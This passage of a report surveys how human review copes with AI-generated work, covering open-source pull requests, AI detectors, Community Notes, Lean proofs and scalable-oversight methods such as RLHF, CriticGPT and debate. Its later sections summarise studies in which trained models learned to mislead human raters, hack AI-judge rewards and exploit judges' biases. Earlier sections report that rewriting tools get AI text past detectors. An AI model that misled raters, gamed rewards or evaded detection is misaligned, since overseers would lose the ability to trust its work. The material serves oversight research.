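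Blocking contributions from untrusted accounts saves review time but does much less for security. Chiang points out that the harmful releases in two major attacks, the backdoor in the compression tool xz and the Shai-Hulud worm, came from accounts that projects already trusted. Exemptions based on account age and past work could help a patient attacker. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, one commenter suspected that people were already building realistic GitHub profiles for such attacks.

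### Help for projects with one maintainer

In his Brussels talk, reported by Brockmeier, Stenberg said that the median project has a single maintainer. For such a project, a usable outside fix can be worth much more than the time it takes to read. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, estimates that 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that the early AI fixes he saw covered up symptoms and weren't worth merging, but that those from the past year have mostly come close to what is needed. Users who once reported a bug and waited for him to find a free evening can now send a patch.

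Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, describes the same move from bug reports to pull requests as a burden. He suspects that many contributors have never used the software and only want a busier GitHub profile to show employers. The two accounts are compatible, because someone whose terminal malfunctions knows what the fix should achieve and can tell whether it worked, while someone who asked a chatbot to find projects to improve may know neither. A well-known project also looks better on a CV than a small library, so a larger share of the small library's pull requests may be useful.

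AI can also help maintainers, but it isn't clear how much. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, recall that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025. They consider their newer data unreliable, largely because many developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who refuse probably gain more than average from AI, so the new data are likely to understate the benefit. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests by late June 2026, and its maintainers turned to teams of agents to work through them.

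### Fewer routes to becoming a maintainer

Maintainers used to accept some inefficiency in reviewing beginners' work because a few of those beginners would later help maintain the project. An older study cited by Rahman and colleagues found that casual contributors made up 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of the changes. A project could therefore turn them all away and lose little code at first, but it would later have nobody ready to take over when a maintainer leaves.

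*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* estimates that one-time contributors' merge rate in 2025 was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Maintainers may have become less patient with these contributors, or the contributors may have submitted worse changes. Some projects had stopped assigning tasks to newcomers. The ESLint project, which maintains a tool that checks JavaScript code, has stopped paying contributors (Gooding, 2026, *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*).

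Teaching newcomers gets harder even when a project still accepts their contributions. Mentors could once see from a beginner's mistakes what the beginner had misunderstood, but as one wrote on a mailing list, "Now these gaps are smeared by LLM". Lamb used to give new contributors priority because DataFusion needed programmers and he saw teaching them as an investment. Now his comments often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes, and he doubts that either side learns anything. He plans to concentrate on people who use the software. He also thinks that beginners can learn programming faster from AI tools than from overworked maintainers, so they may lose less than the project does. But AI tools can't give them a record of working well with a particular team.

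Small, well-defined bugs were good first tasks for newcomers, but they also suit agents. If maintainers give these bugs to their own agents, newcomers lose a way to start contributing, even at a project that receives no slop. No study has yet measured whether fewer people become maintainers. Becoming one usually takes years, so the effect of changes made in 2026 can't be visible yet.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 reviewers, who did not want to reject newcomers' AI-assisted work on principle. They cared less about a contributor's profile than about whether the contributor took part in the review, explained the change and would maintain it later. They were answering a survey, though, and might be less generous with fifty changes waiting. Lamb's experience shows that an agent can also write the replies, so a contributor's commitment to maintaining the code is the hardest part to fake and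 the slowest to verify.

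## Software that checks AI output

Software can process a submission in seconds, while reviewers need minutes or hours, so it is an obvious way to reduce their workload. How much work it saves depends on what it checks. A program that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a text leaves reviewers far more to do than one that verifies a mathematical proof, even if both are almost always right.

### AI detectors

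Pangram and GPTZero, two commercial AI detectors, look for patterns more typical of language models than of people. They don't check whether the text is true. Pangram scores a text segment by segment and combines the scores into a label, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). GPTZero labels a text as human-written, AI-written or mixed, and gives a confidence level.

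Current detectors do far better on unaltered human text than the ones Stack Exchange tested in 2023. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.3% of people who had applied before ChatGPT could have helped them, and GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8%, counting only its high-confidence verdicts. Applicants from abroad were no more likely to be wrongly flagged, which had been Stack Exchange's main worry. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), both tools correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts.

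AI detectors still disagree with each other. The newspaper study ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-written, and the two tools gave different results for 118. Pangram labelled 108 of those AI-written, but GPTZero did not. The test used an older version of Pangram, and it can't show which tool was right.

Both tools have much more trouble with reworked text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model produce new versions of 306 research abstracts from 2013–15, then ran them through Undetectable AI, a tool that rewrites text to evade detectors.

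| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| Original reworded by AI | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract written by AI from the article | 97% | 84% |
| All AI versions after the rewriting tool | 1.5% | 4% |

Karr and colleagues use the reworded abstracts to represent the polishing that many rules allow. The match is slightly loose, since they asked the model to improve the prose and not just to correct grammar. They also tried only one rewriting tool and didn't check whether its output kept the scientific meaning. But the gap is so large that they are probably still right that someone who has AI polish their own work is much more likely to be flagged than someone who generates everything with AI and then disguises it.

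When AI text is rare, even a detector that seldom flags human writing can produce a large share of false accusations. Suppose a community receives 10,000 submissions, of which AI wrote 100, and its detector catches 90% of the AI texts and wrongly flags 0.8% of the others. It will flag 90 AI texts and 79 human ones, so almost half of the accusations are false. If AI wrote 2,000 of the submissions, the same detector would flag 1,800 AI texts and 64 human ones, and only about 3% of the accusations would be false. If AI wrote 100 but the authors used a rewriting tool that cut the detector's catch rate to 4%, it would flag four AI texts and 79 human ones.

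Moderators who rely on their own sense of style do worse than the software. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate how likely it was that AI had written each of 100 essays, half of them labelled AI-written by GPTZero. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would have rated the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether AI had actually written them.

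A detector can correctly flag text as AI-written without showing that anything in it is wrong. Wiki Education therefore uses Pangram only to choose which passages a person should compare with their sources. This works as long as AI text fails the source check more often than other text does. As chatbots get better at citing sources, a flag will become weaker evidence of errors, even if the detector recognises AI text just as well. Rewriting tools can also hide the signs of AI while leaving unsupported claims in place.

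### AI reviewers of code and citations

An AI code reviewer reads a pull request and comments on it, as a maintainer would. Its comments are opinions, so someone still has to decide which ones are right. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 22,000 comments by 16 such tools in 178 projects and found that the tools' effectiveness varied widely. Programmers were more likely to change the code when a comment was short, included a code snippet and came from a review someone had requested. Tools that commented on individual blocks of changed code also did better.

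A change in the code doesn't prove that the tool's comment was correct, because a programmer may follow bad advice or make a harmless change just to resolve the comment. The curl team's verdicts on the findings from Anthropic's scanner are a better measure, though they cover only one project and a scan of existing code. About nine in ten findings were real mistakes, but the team still had to work out which ones mattered.

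Whether people catch more errors with such a tool depends on how carefully they read the code it doesn't flag. Suppose a maintainer working alone finds 70% of mistakes, and the software finds 60%. If the maintainer still reads everything as carefully as before, and the mistakes they miss are independent of those the software misses, together they find 88%. If the maintainer only reads what the software flags, they find at most 60%, less than they would find without it.

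Experiments in medicine show how strongly people can defer to automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. Programmers may defer less because they can run the code to check a tool's comment, but running it won't draw their attention to a mistake the tool missed.

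Software that checks citations can test whether a source exists or whether it supports the claim. The social network X runs both tests in Community Notes, its system for adding volunteers' corrections to misleading posts. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system for X, describe the tests in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Before an AI program may submit notes to the public raters, at least 95% of its last 50 trial notes must contain links that open. This link test stops programs that invent web addresses, but it would have missed most of the faults in Wiki Education's audit.

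X's own AI note writer, the Community Writer, also checks what the sources show. When a post contains pictures or video, a language model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. For example, if a draft note says a photo is being used out of context, the cited page must contain the same photo. When the model rejects a draft, the program runs the check three more times and keeps the draft only if it passes all three.

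These repeats mainly help good drafts pass. If each answer is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the share of good drafts that pass rises from 80% to 90%, while the share of bad ones rises only from 20% to 20.6%. But a model asked the same thing four times will tend to repeat its mistakes, so the real benefit is probably smaller. Miller and colleagues tested two other parts of the program separately, but not this part, so its error rate isn't known.

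A citation checker also has to be able to open the source. The researcher Renée DiResta runs an AI program that drafts notes about American elections. She writes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that state and local government websites often block automated visitors, so her program has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to report what an official has already published. In July 2026, Wiki Education was still looking for a way to automatically compare claims on Wikipedia with their sources.

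### AI writers with human raters

Community Notes lets AI programs write notes, but human volunteers decide which ones appear. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed this, and X accepted the first AI writer in September 2025. Volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and a note appears under the post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful.

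The rating rule works by separating a note's quality from its political appeal. In the version described by Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, each rating *r*, from 0 for not helpful to 1 for helpful, is modelled as

*r* = *m* + *a* + *q* + *vs* + noise.

Here *m* is the average level of all ratings, *a* is how generous the rater is, *q* is the note's quality, *v* is the rater's viewpoint and *s* is the note's slant. The software estimates all five from the ratings alone, so it infers viewpoints from who has agreed with whom.

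Suppose *m* = 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and each has a viewpoint of +1 or −1. Fifteen raters on one side find a note helpful, and five on the other side don't. The note has 75% approval, but a slant of 0.5 explains every rating exactly, so its estimated quality is zero. Seven of ten raters on each side find another note helpful. Its approval is 70% on both sides, so its estimated slant is zero and its quality is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, which ranks it above the first note.

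The software also pulls *q* towards zero when there are few ratings. It adds up the part of each rating that the other terms don't explain, and divides the sum by the number of ratings plus a constant. If the constant is 5 and the unexplained part averages 0.3, five ratings give a *q* of 0.15 and fifty give 0.27. A note needs at least ten ratings to appear.

The system treats new raters as politically neutral until it has enough data on them, which is a weakness because neutral raters have the most influence on its quality estimates. It also gives careless raters as much weight as careful ones. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose past ratings tracked quality. In tests on past data for widely seen notes, their method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the existing method's accuracy. But they had to measure accuracy using the ratings themselves, because no list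 of correct verdicts exists.

The rule shows only that people with different views found a note helpful, not that the note is true. Miller and colleagues do cite a study, from before AI writers joined, in which 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate.

Studies seem to conflict on whether AI notes are displayed more often than human notes. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes were displayed between September 2025 and March 2026. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. They found that 13% of the AI notes were displayed, compared with 18% of the human notes.

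The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. AI writers can only work on posts that X's users have already questioned, while people can write about anything. Human notes on the posts in Li and Bakker's study did about twice as well as human notes in general, which suggests that these posts were easier to write successful notes for. Their program was also at a disadvantage because, on posts with both AI and human notes, two-thirds of the human notes came first and had longer to collect ratings. When they counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones, at 0.21 against 0.18. So raters seem to find AI notes at least as good as human ones, but not twice as good.

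The programs that write AI notes, like curl's scanner, are better at finding errors than at judging whether anyone needs to hear about them. When raters marked an AI note as unhelpful, the most common reason was that the post didn't need a note. R Street found this reason in 51% of such ratings, compared with 42% for human notes. In one case, the AI correctly explained where a cartoon character came from but missed that the post was a joke.

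### How X protects its raters

AI writers could easily have swamped the volunteers who rate notes. X prevents this by limiting how many notes an AI account can submit each day, based on how its past notes fared. Roughly, an account's score is its displayed notes minus its rejected ones, divided by its total. An account that scores 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may submit 500. Notes that hardly anyone has rated don't count against the account. Unlike arXiv's flat cap of two papers a month, this limit rises for accounts that use reviewers' time well.

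The Community Writer also discards most of its work. Over four weeks in June 2026, it produced about 240,000 drafts, counting second attempts and revisions, and submitted about 40,000. About 3,600 were displayed. It deletes a submitted note after as few as three ratings if the note looks likely to fail. As a result, it took up only 22% of ratings while supplying 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones. Since AI writers joined, the daily number of displayed notes has risen by 86%. These are X's own figures, but the data on notes and ratings are public.

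Notes still don't get enough ratings. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that 88% of all notes were waiting for more ratings in October 2026, a share that had been fairly stable for three years. Many accurate notes also fail because the two political sides don't agree on them. When an influencer claimed that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, people and AI programs both submitted corrections, but none was displayed. The rule against one-sided notes thus produces false rejects on the subjects where corrections may matter most.

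Control over note writing is also more concentrated than it looked. Indicator reported in May 2026 that eight AI accounts had written half of all visible notes. By September, six accounts had written 55%, and in October it became clear that X ran all six. Miller and colleagues say that these accounts follow the same rules as everyone else's. DiResta points out that X can still use its own AI model and search its own posts for free, while outsiders have to pay.

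Volunteers still decide which notes X publishes. But the Community Writer learns from notes that raters approved in the past, so it gets better at earning approval, whether or not its notes become more accurate. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw no need to write another note. It could also mean that some had stopped checking for themselves, although R Street found that the number of human notes held fairly steady up to March.

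### Grokipedia's silent queue

AI also made the decisions at Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that the AI company xAI launched in October 2025. Readers could suggest changes to articles, and xAI's model Grok accepted or rejected them. At first, the median decision took about three minutes. Human reviewers on Wikipedia couldn't match that speed, but speed doesn't show whether the decisions were right.

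Grokipedia stopped issuing decisions on suggested edits around 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions from the following three months. They also compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after that date, and none had changed. The form kept accepting suggestions, and 13,002 were waiting by August. Spam had not overwhelmed the system, since 97% of the suggestions were tagged as factual updates and Grok had been accepting about three-quarters of those.

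The public log of past decisions was unreliable too. After Grok apparently rewrote much of the encyclopedia in March, the log changed many suggestions from accepted to rejected because the passages they referred to no longer existed, although some of the suggested changes were still in the articles. Монахова reports in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* that updates later resumed.

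When Stack Overflow's moderators went on strike, they published an open letter. When Grokipedia stopped answering suggestions, its owner gave no notice, and it had no reviewers who could object or explain. Frequent contributors were the first to notice. An AI reviewer can remove the shortage of reviewer hours, but a single company's decision or a technical fault can then reduce review capacity to zero overnight.

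### Proof checkers

Lean is a computer language in which people and AI systems can write mathematical proofs precisely enough for software to check. The author states the theorem formally and supplies a proof. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions or previously checked results. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

Lean's check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how. An AI may fail a thousand times before it produces a proof that works, and it may be unable to explain that proof, but the check is still reliable because a wrong step will fail however persuasive it looks. Anyone can rerun the check on their own computer, though they still have to trust the axioms and the kernel, which is small enough for experts to examine closely. An author can leave a gap in a proof or add a convenient assumption, but Lean can list every assumption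 a theorem relies on.

Lean should therefore never accept an invalid proof unless its kernel has a bug. But it will reject a correct argument that skips a step, so a failed check doesn't show that the theorem is false.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and the proof passed Lean's check, as the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts (2026) reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* The conjecture concerns polyhedra, flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. It held that you can always get from one corner to another along the edges in fairly few steps, with the number limited for every polyhedron by the same fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions.

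People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim. To disprove the conjecture, the theorem has to state that for every polynomial there is a polyhedron that needs more steps than that polynomial allows. Suppose someone had instead written that some polyhedron needs more steps than its number of sides minus its number of dimensions. This looks similar, but Francisco Santos had already found such a shape in 2010, and it leaves the polynomial conjecture open. Lean would accept a valid proof of either statement, so a mathematician has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, such as those of a polyhedron and a path. This takes expertise, but much less time than following the whole proof, and the time doesn't increase with the proof's length.

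### When people can write down what they want

Proof checkers save so much work because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to know. Programmers sometimes can too, but it is easy to leave something out. For example, if the only formal requirement for a program that sorts numbers is that its output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The output must also be required to contain the same numbers as the input, each as many times as before. With that requirement added, a checked proof covers every possible list, not just the ones someone tested.

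No one has written down exactly what makes a feature worth maintaining for years, an encyclopedia article balanced, or a correction necessary, so software can only check for something related, such as human-sounding prose or a record of good ratings. Submitters can then score better on that measure without improving the work, as they do when they use rewriting tools to get text past AI detectors. Barring a bug, only a valid proof can pass Lean's check, so the remaining risk is that the statement being proved was badly chosen.

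Many tasks can be divided so that software checks the part that has an exact answer. For example, Wiki Education asks contributors for quotations. A text search can confirm the wording of a quotation, so a person only has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim.

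## Where human judgement enters scalable oversight

Where software can't fully check a model's work, training depends on human judgement at some point. The main oversight designs differ in what people judge, how often they judge it, and how far a wrong judgement spreads.

### Learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers or pick the better of two. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these judgements. They then adjust the original model over many rounds so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

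People judge only the answers used to train the reward model. For example, 20,000 comparisons at three minutes each would take 1,000 hours, whether the reward model then scored a million answers or a billion. But the reward model also learns people's mistakes. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, the reward model will too, and the model trained on its scores will learn to sound confident.

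Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect on two tasks with known answers. They trained small models, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training without telling them which were which. Thirty-five people had three minutes per question about a long text, and ten students had ten minutes per program, which they could run and test.

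| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Public votes on chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were correct hardly more often. On the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests people tried. People spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

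Giving the original raters more time might not have prevented this. People with no time limit made the judgements behind the first reward in the table, and approval of wrong answers still rose by 24 points. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often. The models were tiny by current standards, so the percentages don't carry over to today's systems, but the incentive to exploit raters' mistakes doesn't depend on model size.

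### Critiques written by AI

A second approach gives the human judge a list of possible faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that comments on programs written by ChatGPT. To train it, contractors mostly inserted subtle bugs into a program and wrote down what they had done. They then rated several AI critiques of the edited program, and developers used the ratings to train a reward model and then the critic. Knowing which bugs had been inserted made it easier for contractors to see which critiques had missed something.

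When CriticGPT is used, a person keeps, edits or deletes its comments, so each program still needs a human judgement. Such judgements can be slow. Contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique, yet caught far fewer inserted bugs than CriticGPT. For ChatGPT's own errors, rather than inserted ones, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training data that raters had called flawless, so raters had evidently accepted many flawed answers during ordinary feedback.

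CriticGPT, an AI code reviewer, sometimes invented bugs. People working with it wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and reported fewer invented problems than CriticGPT did by itself. A hurried person could lose both benefits by deferring to it, as with other AI code reviewers. Contractors were already less likely to add their own comments than to keep or remove CriticGPT's.

*Recursive reward modelling*, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, repeats this kind of help at several levels. Developers first use human feedback to train assistants on tasks that people can judge, such as checking whether a summary matches a chapter. People then use those assistants to judge work on a harder task, such as summarising the whole book, and developers train a new model on those judgements. That model can then help people judge work on even harder tasks.

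Each level needs its own set of human judgements. If one level takes 20,000 comparisons, four take 80,000, though the total still doesn't grow with the number of answers scored. The assistants are meant to keep each judgement short enough for a person to make. But if hurried people approve assistants that are convincing but wrong, those assistants will distort the judgements at every later level, where people are less able to notice.

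### Is judging easier than producing?

All these designs assume that people can judge work they couldn't easily have produced. McAleese and colleagues justify RLHF on the grounds that people can typically evaluate an AI's output faster and more easily than they can demonstrate the ideal output. In his recorded talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike acknowledges exceptions such as encryption, which is much easier to do than to break. But he argues that the claim holds for academic research, including AI safety research.

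Checking a sudoku is easier than solving it, since a puzzle that takes half an hour to solve may take a minute to check. The post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a counterexample from computer science. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will stop. The post argues that examples like sudoku come from a class of problems defined by having easily checked solutions, so they can't support a general rule.

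One reply is that a judge doesn't have to assess every possible program. The judge can ask for a simpler program whenever it isn't obvious that the one submitted will stop. This works if a simpler version exists and refusing takes little effort, but it rejects some good work that is hard to explain.

A more practical objection is that work often has important qualities that people can't easily check. A customer can see that an app opens and looks right, but not that it is free of security holes. Showing that requires examining the whole app, just as showing that a source cited on Wikipedia doesn't contain a claim requires reading the whole source.

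The experiments show that judging answers can be hard, but they don't show that producing them is easier. The students in Wen's study misjudged 31% of the programs even before the model was trained with RLHF, but they might have done worse at writing the programs themselves. Whether people find judging easier than producing also matters less once an AI does the producing. If a mathematician needs a year to write a proof and a month to check it, checking is much easier but still far too slow for training a model on thousands of proofs.

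Critiques and debate depend on the weaker claim that a person can recognise a fault more easily once someone has pointed it out. CriticGPT's raters agreed with each other more when they had a description of the known bug. Critiques help only if the critic finds the important faults and the person can tell real faults from invented ones.

### Debate with a human judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a training method in 2018. Two equally capable models defend opposing answers and respond to each other's arguments. A judge, who may know much less than either model, picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. The judge makes one decision per debate and doesn't have to work out the answer alone. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

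In 2022 experiments, short debates about stories didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In later studies, debate helped judges who couldn't see a text that the debaters could see. It did better than *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, whether or not it is correct. When judges and debaters had the same information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

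*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people, collecting 507 human judgements across five experiments. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words, so a debate took perhaps three minutes to read.

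Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no significant change (51.3% to 48.8%). The gain from debate is large, but random guessing would score 50%, and many participants still chose the wrong statement after reading the debate. The researchers had designed the study so that about half the participants started with a false general belief about the subject. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%.

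The effect may also be narrow. When people answered a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues count this as a benefit that carries over to related questions, but the increase was not statistically significant in their test.

Skilful presentation can mislead judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early suggestion meant to stay in the judge's mind. The underlying story and the other side's speeches stayed the same. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

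No technique had a significant effect by itself, so the study can't show which one worked. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical piece of jargon probably has less effect. But training similarly selects for whatever wins. If both debaters learned the same techniques, the effects on the verdicts might cancel out while the debates became harder to follow.

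*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that debate is too demanding for weak judges. It proposes that the models instead work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check. This approach may suit a hurried judge better, but if both models make the same mistake, the judge has no disagreement to examine.

### How a judge's work can stay small

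Reading a whole debate is impractical if the work under dispute has a million steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that the judge may need to check only one of them. The first debater writes out every step. The second either accepts the work or points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks that step against the earlier ones it depends on. If the step is right, the first debater wins. The second debater searches for errors, so the judge's work doesn't grow with the number of steps.

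*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates that reading log₂(*s*) + 3 bits of the record is enough to judge a debate about a computation of *s* simple logical operations. For about a million operations, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to find the disputed operation and 3 for its claimed result and two inputs. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake.

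People often disagree, so the 2023 paper also covers questions that a person would only probably answer "yes". Suppose a model reviews research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study, saying that 75% of people would call its methods flawed. If its opponent objects, human raters consider that one study. The model wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

The number of ratings needed grows with *K*², where *K* measures how sensitive the conclusion is to people's judgements. If no judgement's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the conclusion's probability changes by less than *K* points. As long as *K* stays the same, longer work needs no more ratings, but the fixed number can be enormous. With *K* = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples at the disputed step. A practical version could probably use far fewer, since these figures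 only have to make a proof work.

The theorem has other demanding assumptions. The first debater must be able to write the entire argument in a form that people could check given enough time. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately, and those judgements must be right on average at any step that might come up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are systematically wrong about some questions.

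Even rare mistakes by a human judge could be serious, because a debater chooses which step the judge sees. If people would misjudge one step in 10,000, a million-step argument would contain about 100 such steps. A judge who checked a random step would rarely hit one, but a dishonest debater needs to find only one. A rushed judge would misjudge more steps, giving the debater more to choose from.

Writing out every step of an argument takes a lot of work. In recursive debate, the first debater instead divides its claim into a few smaller claims, the second picks one to dispute, and they divide that one further. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long pull request. The dispute might narrow to one function, then to a library it uses, then to which version of that library is installed. The judge can look up the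 version without understanding the rest of the code.

A dishonest debater can defeat this method by hiding its error where neither side can find it. Suppose it claims that a huge number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but finding a factor could take too long for any computer. The honest debater knows that one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which to dispute.

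In *prover-estimator debate*, the honest side no longer has to find the false claim. A prover model divides the question into smaller claims, and an estimator model gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. They continue dividing until they reach a question a person can answer, and one human judgement settles the final round. The prover earns rewards mainly by finding errors in the estimator's probabilities. In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. If the prover can't tell which one is false either, it will usually pick a true one and gain little.

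The method works for a true answer only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in its parts have only small effects on the conclusion. If each part is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*, where a low *ρ* means a stable argument. Suppose a drug works in two-thirds of studies. Overturning a quarter of those would remove the majority, so *ρ* = 4 however many studies there are. In a chain of 50 claims that must all be true, *ρ* = 50, so a 2% chance of error in each could make the conclusion worthless.

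The prover must also answer every smaller claim correctly and find a stable way to divide the question. If it can't, the protocol rejects its argument even when the answer is right. This tradeoff allows the protocol to catch hidden errors. The computation the estimator needs also rises steeply with the number of claims per round, so each round can have only a few. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original proof's definition of stability.

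Even one human judgement per debate may require a lot of work in total. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the division. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 5, that is 1/4,096, while the final round alone can be worth up to 1. Training might need a very large number of debates to detect such a small advantage. The guarantee is for the worst case, so the real advantage could be much larger.

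*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the second debater, because two equally able models, one of them truthful, may not be available. Its main method requires that changing a small share of the human judgements never changes the answer. A dishonest model must then falsify many judgements to change the answer, and spot checks can catch it. For example, if it had to falsify at least 1% of them, 300 random checks would find a false one 95% of the time. No such method can work for every problem, because some answers depend on every judgement being right.

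*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tested a single-AI method on small image-recognition problems. On the largest problem, the AI did about 60 times as much work as it would have taken to compute the answer directly. The answers were simple majorities, which a judge could have estimated from a sample without help, so the test shows that the method runs but not yet that it is useful.

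### Written principles and AI feedback

Training on written principles moves most of the human judgement to the beginning. Anthropic researchers introduced this approach in 2022 as *constitutional AI*. People write a list of principles, and a model criticises and revises its own answers to follow them. Developers train the model on the revised answers. An AI then compares pairs of new answers against the principles, and its choices replace human ratings in training the reward model. In the original version, people still rated how helpful the answers were, while the AI judged whether they were harmful.

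The AI's part needs no human to judge individual answers, however many there are. People can spend days wording one principle, far longer than a rater gets for an answer. But a badly worded or missing principle affects every answer it should have covered, and perhaps nobody will read enough of them to notice.

The model can also learn to exploit the AI judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, studied this using mathematics problems whose known answers were withheld from training. A weaker model judged each solution eight times, and the average verdict was the reward. As training continued, the rewards rose, but the judge's verdicts became less accurate and the model solved fewer problems correctly.

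In the debate version, the model also learned to criticise its own solutions, and the judge read the criticism before deciding. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the real answers. The gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which could matter more in practice because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop.

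Without a strict word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but sometimes left too little room for a useful explanation. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

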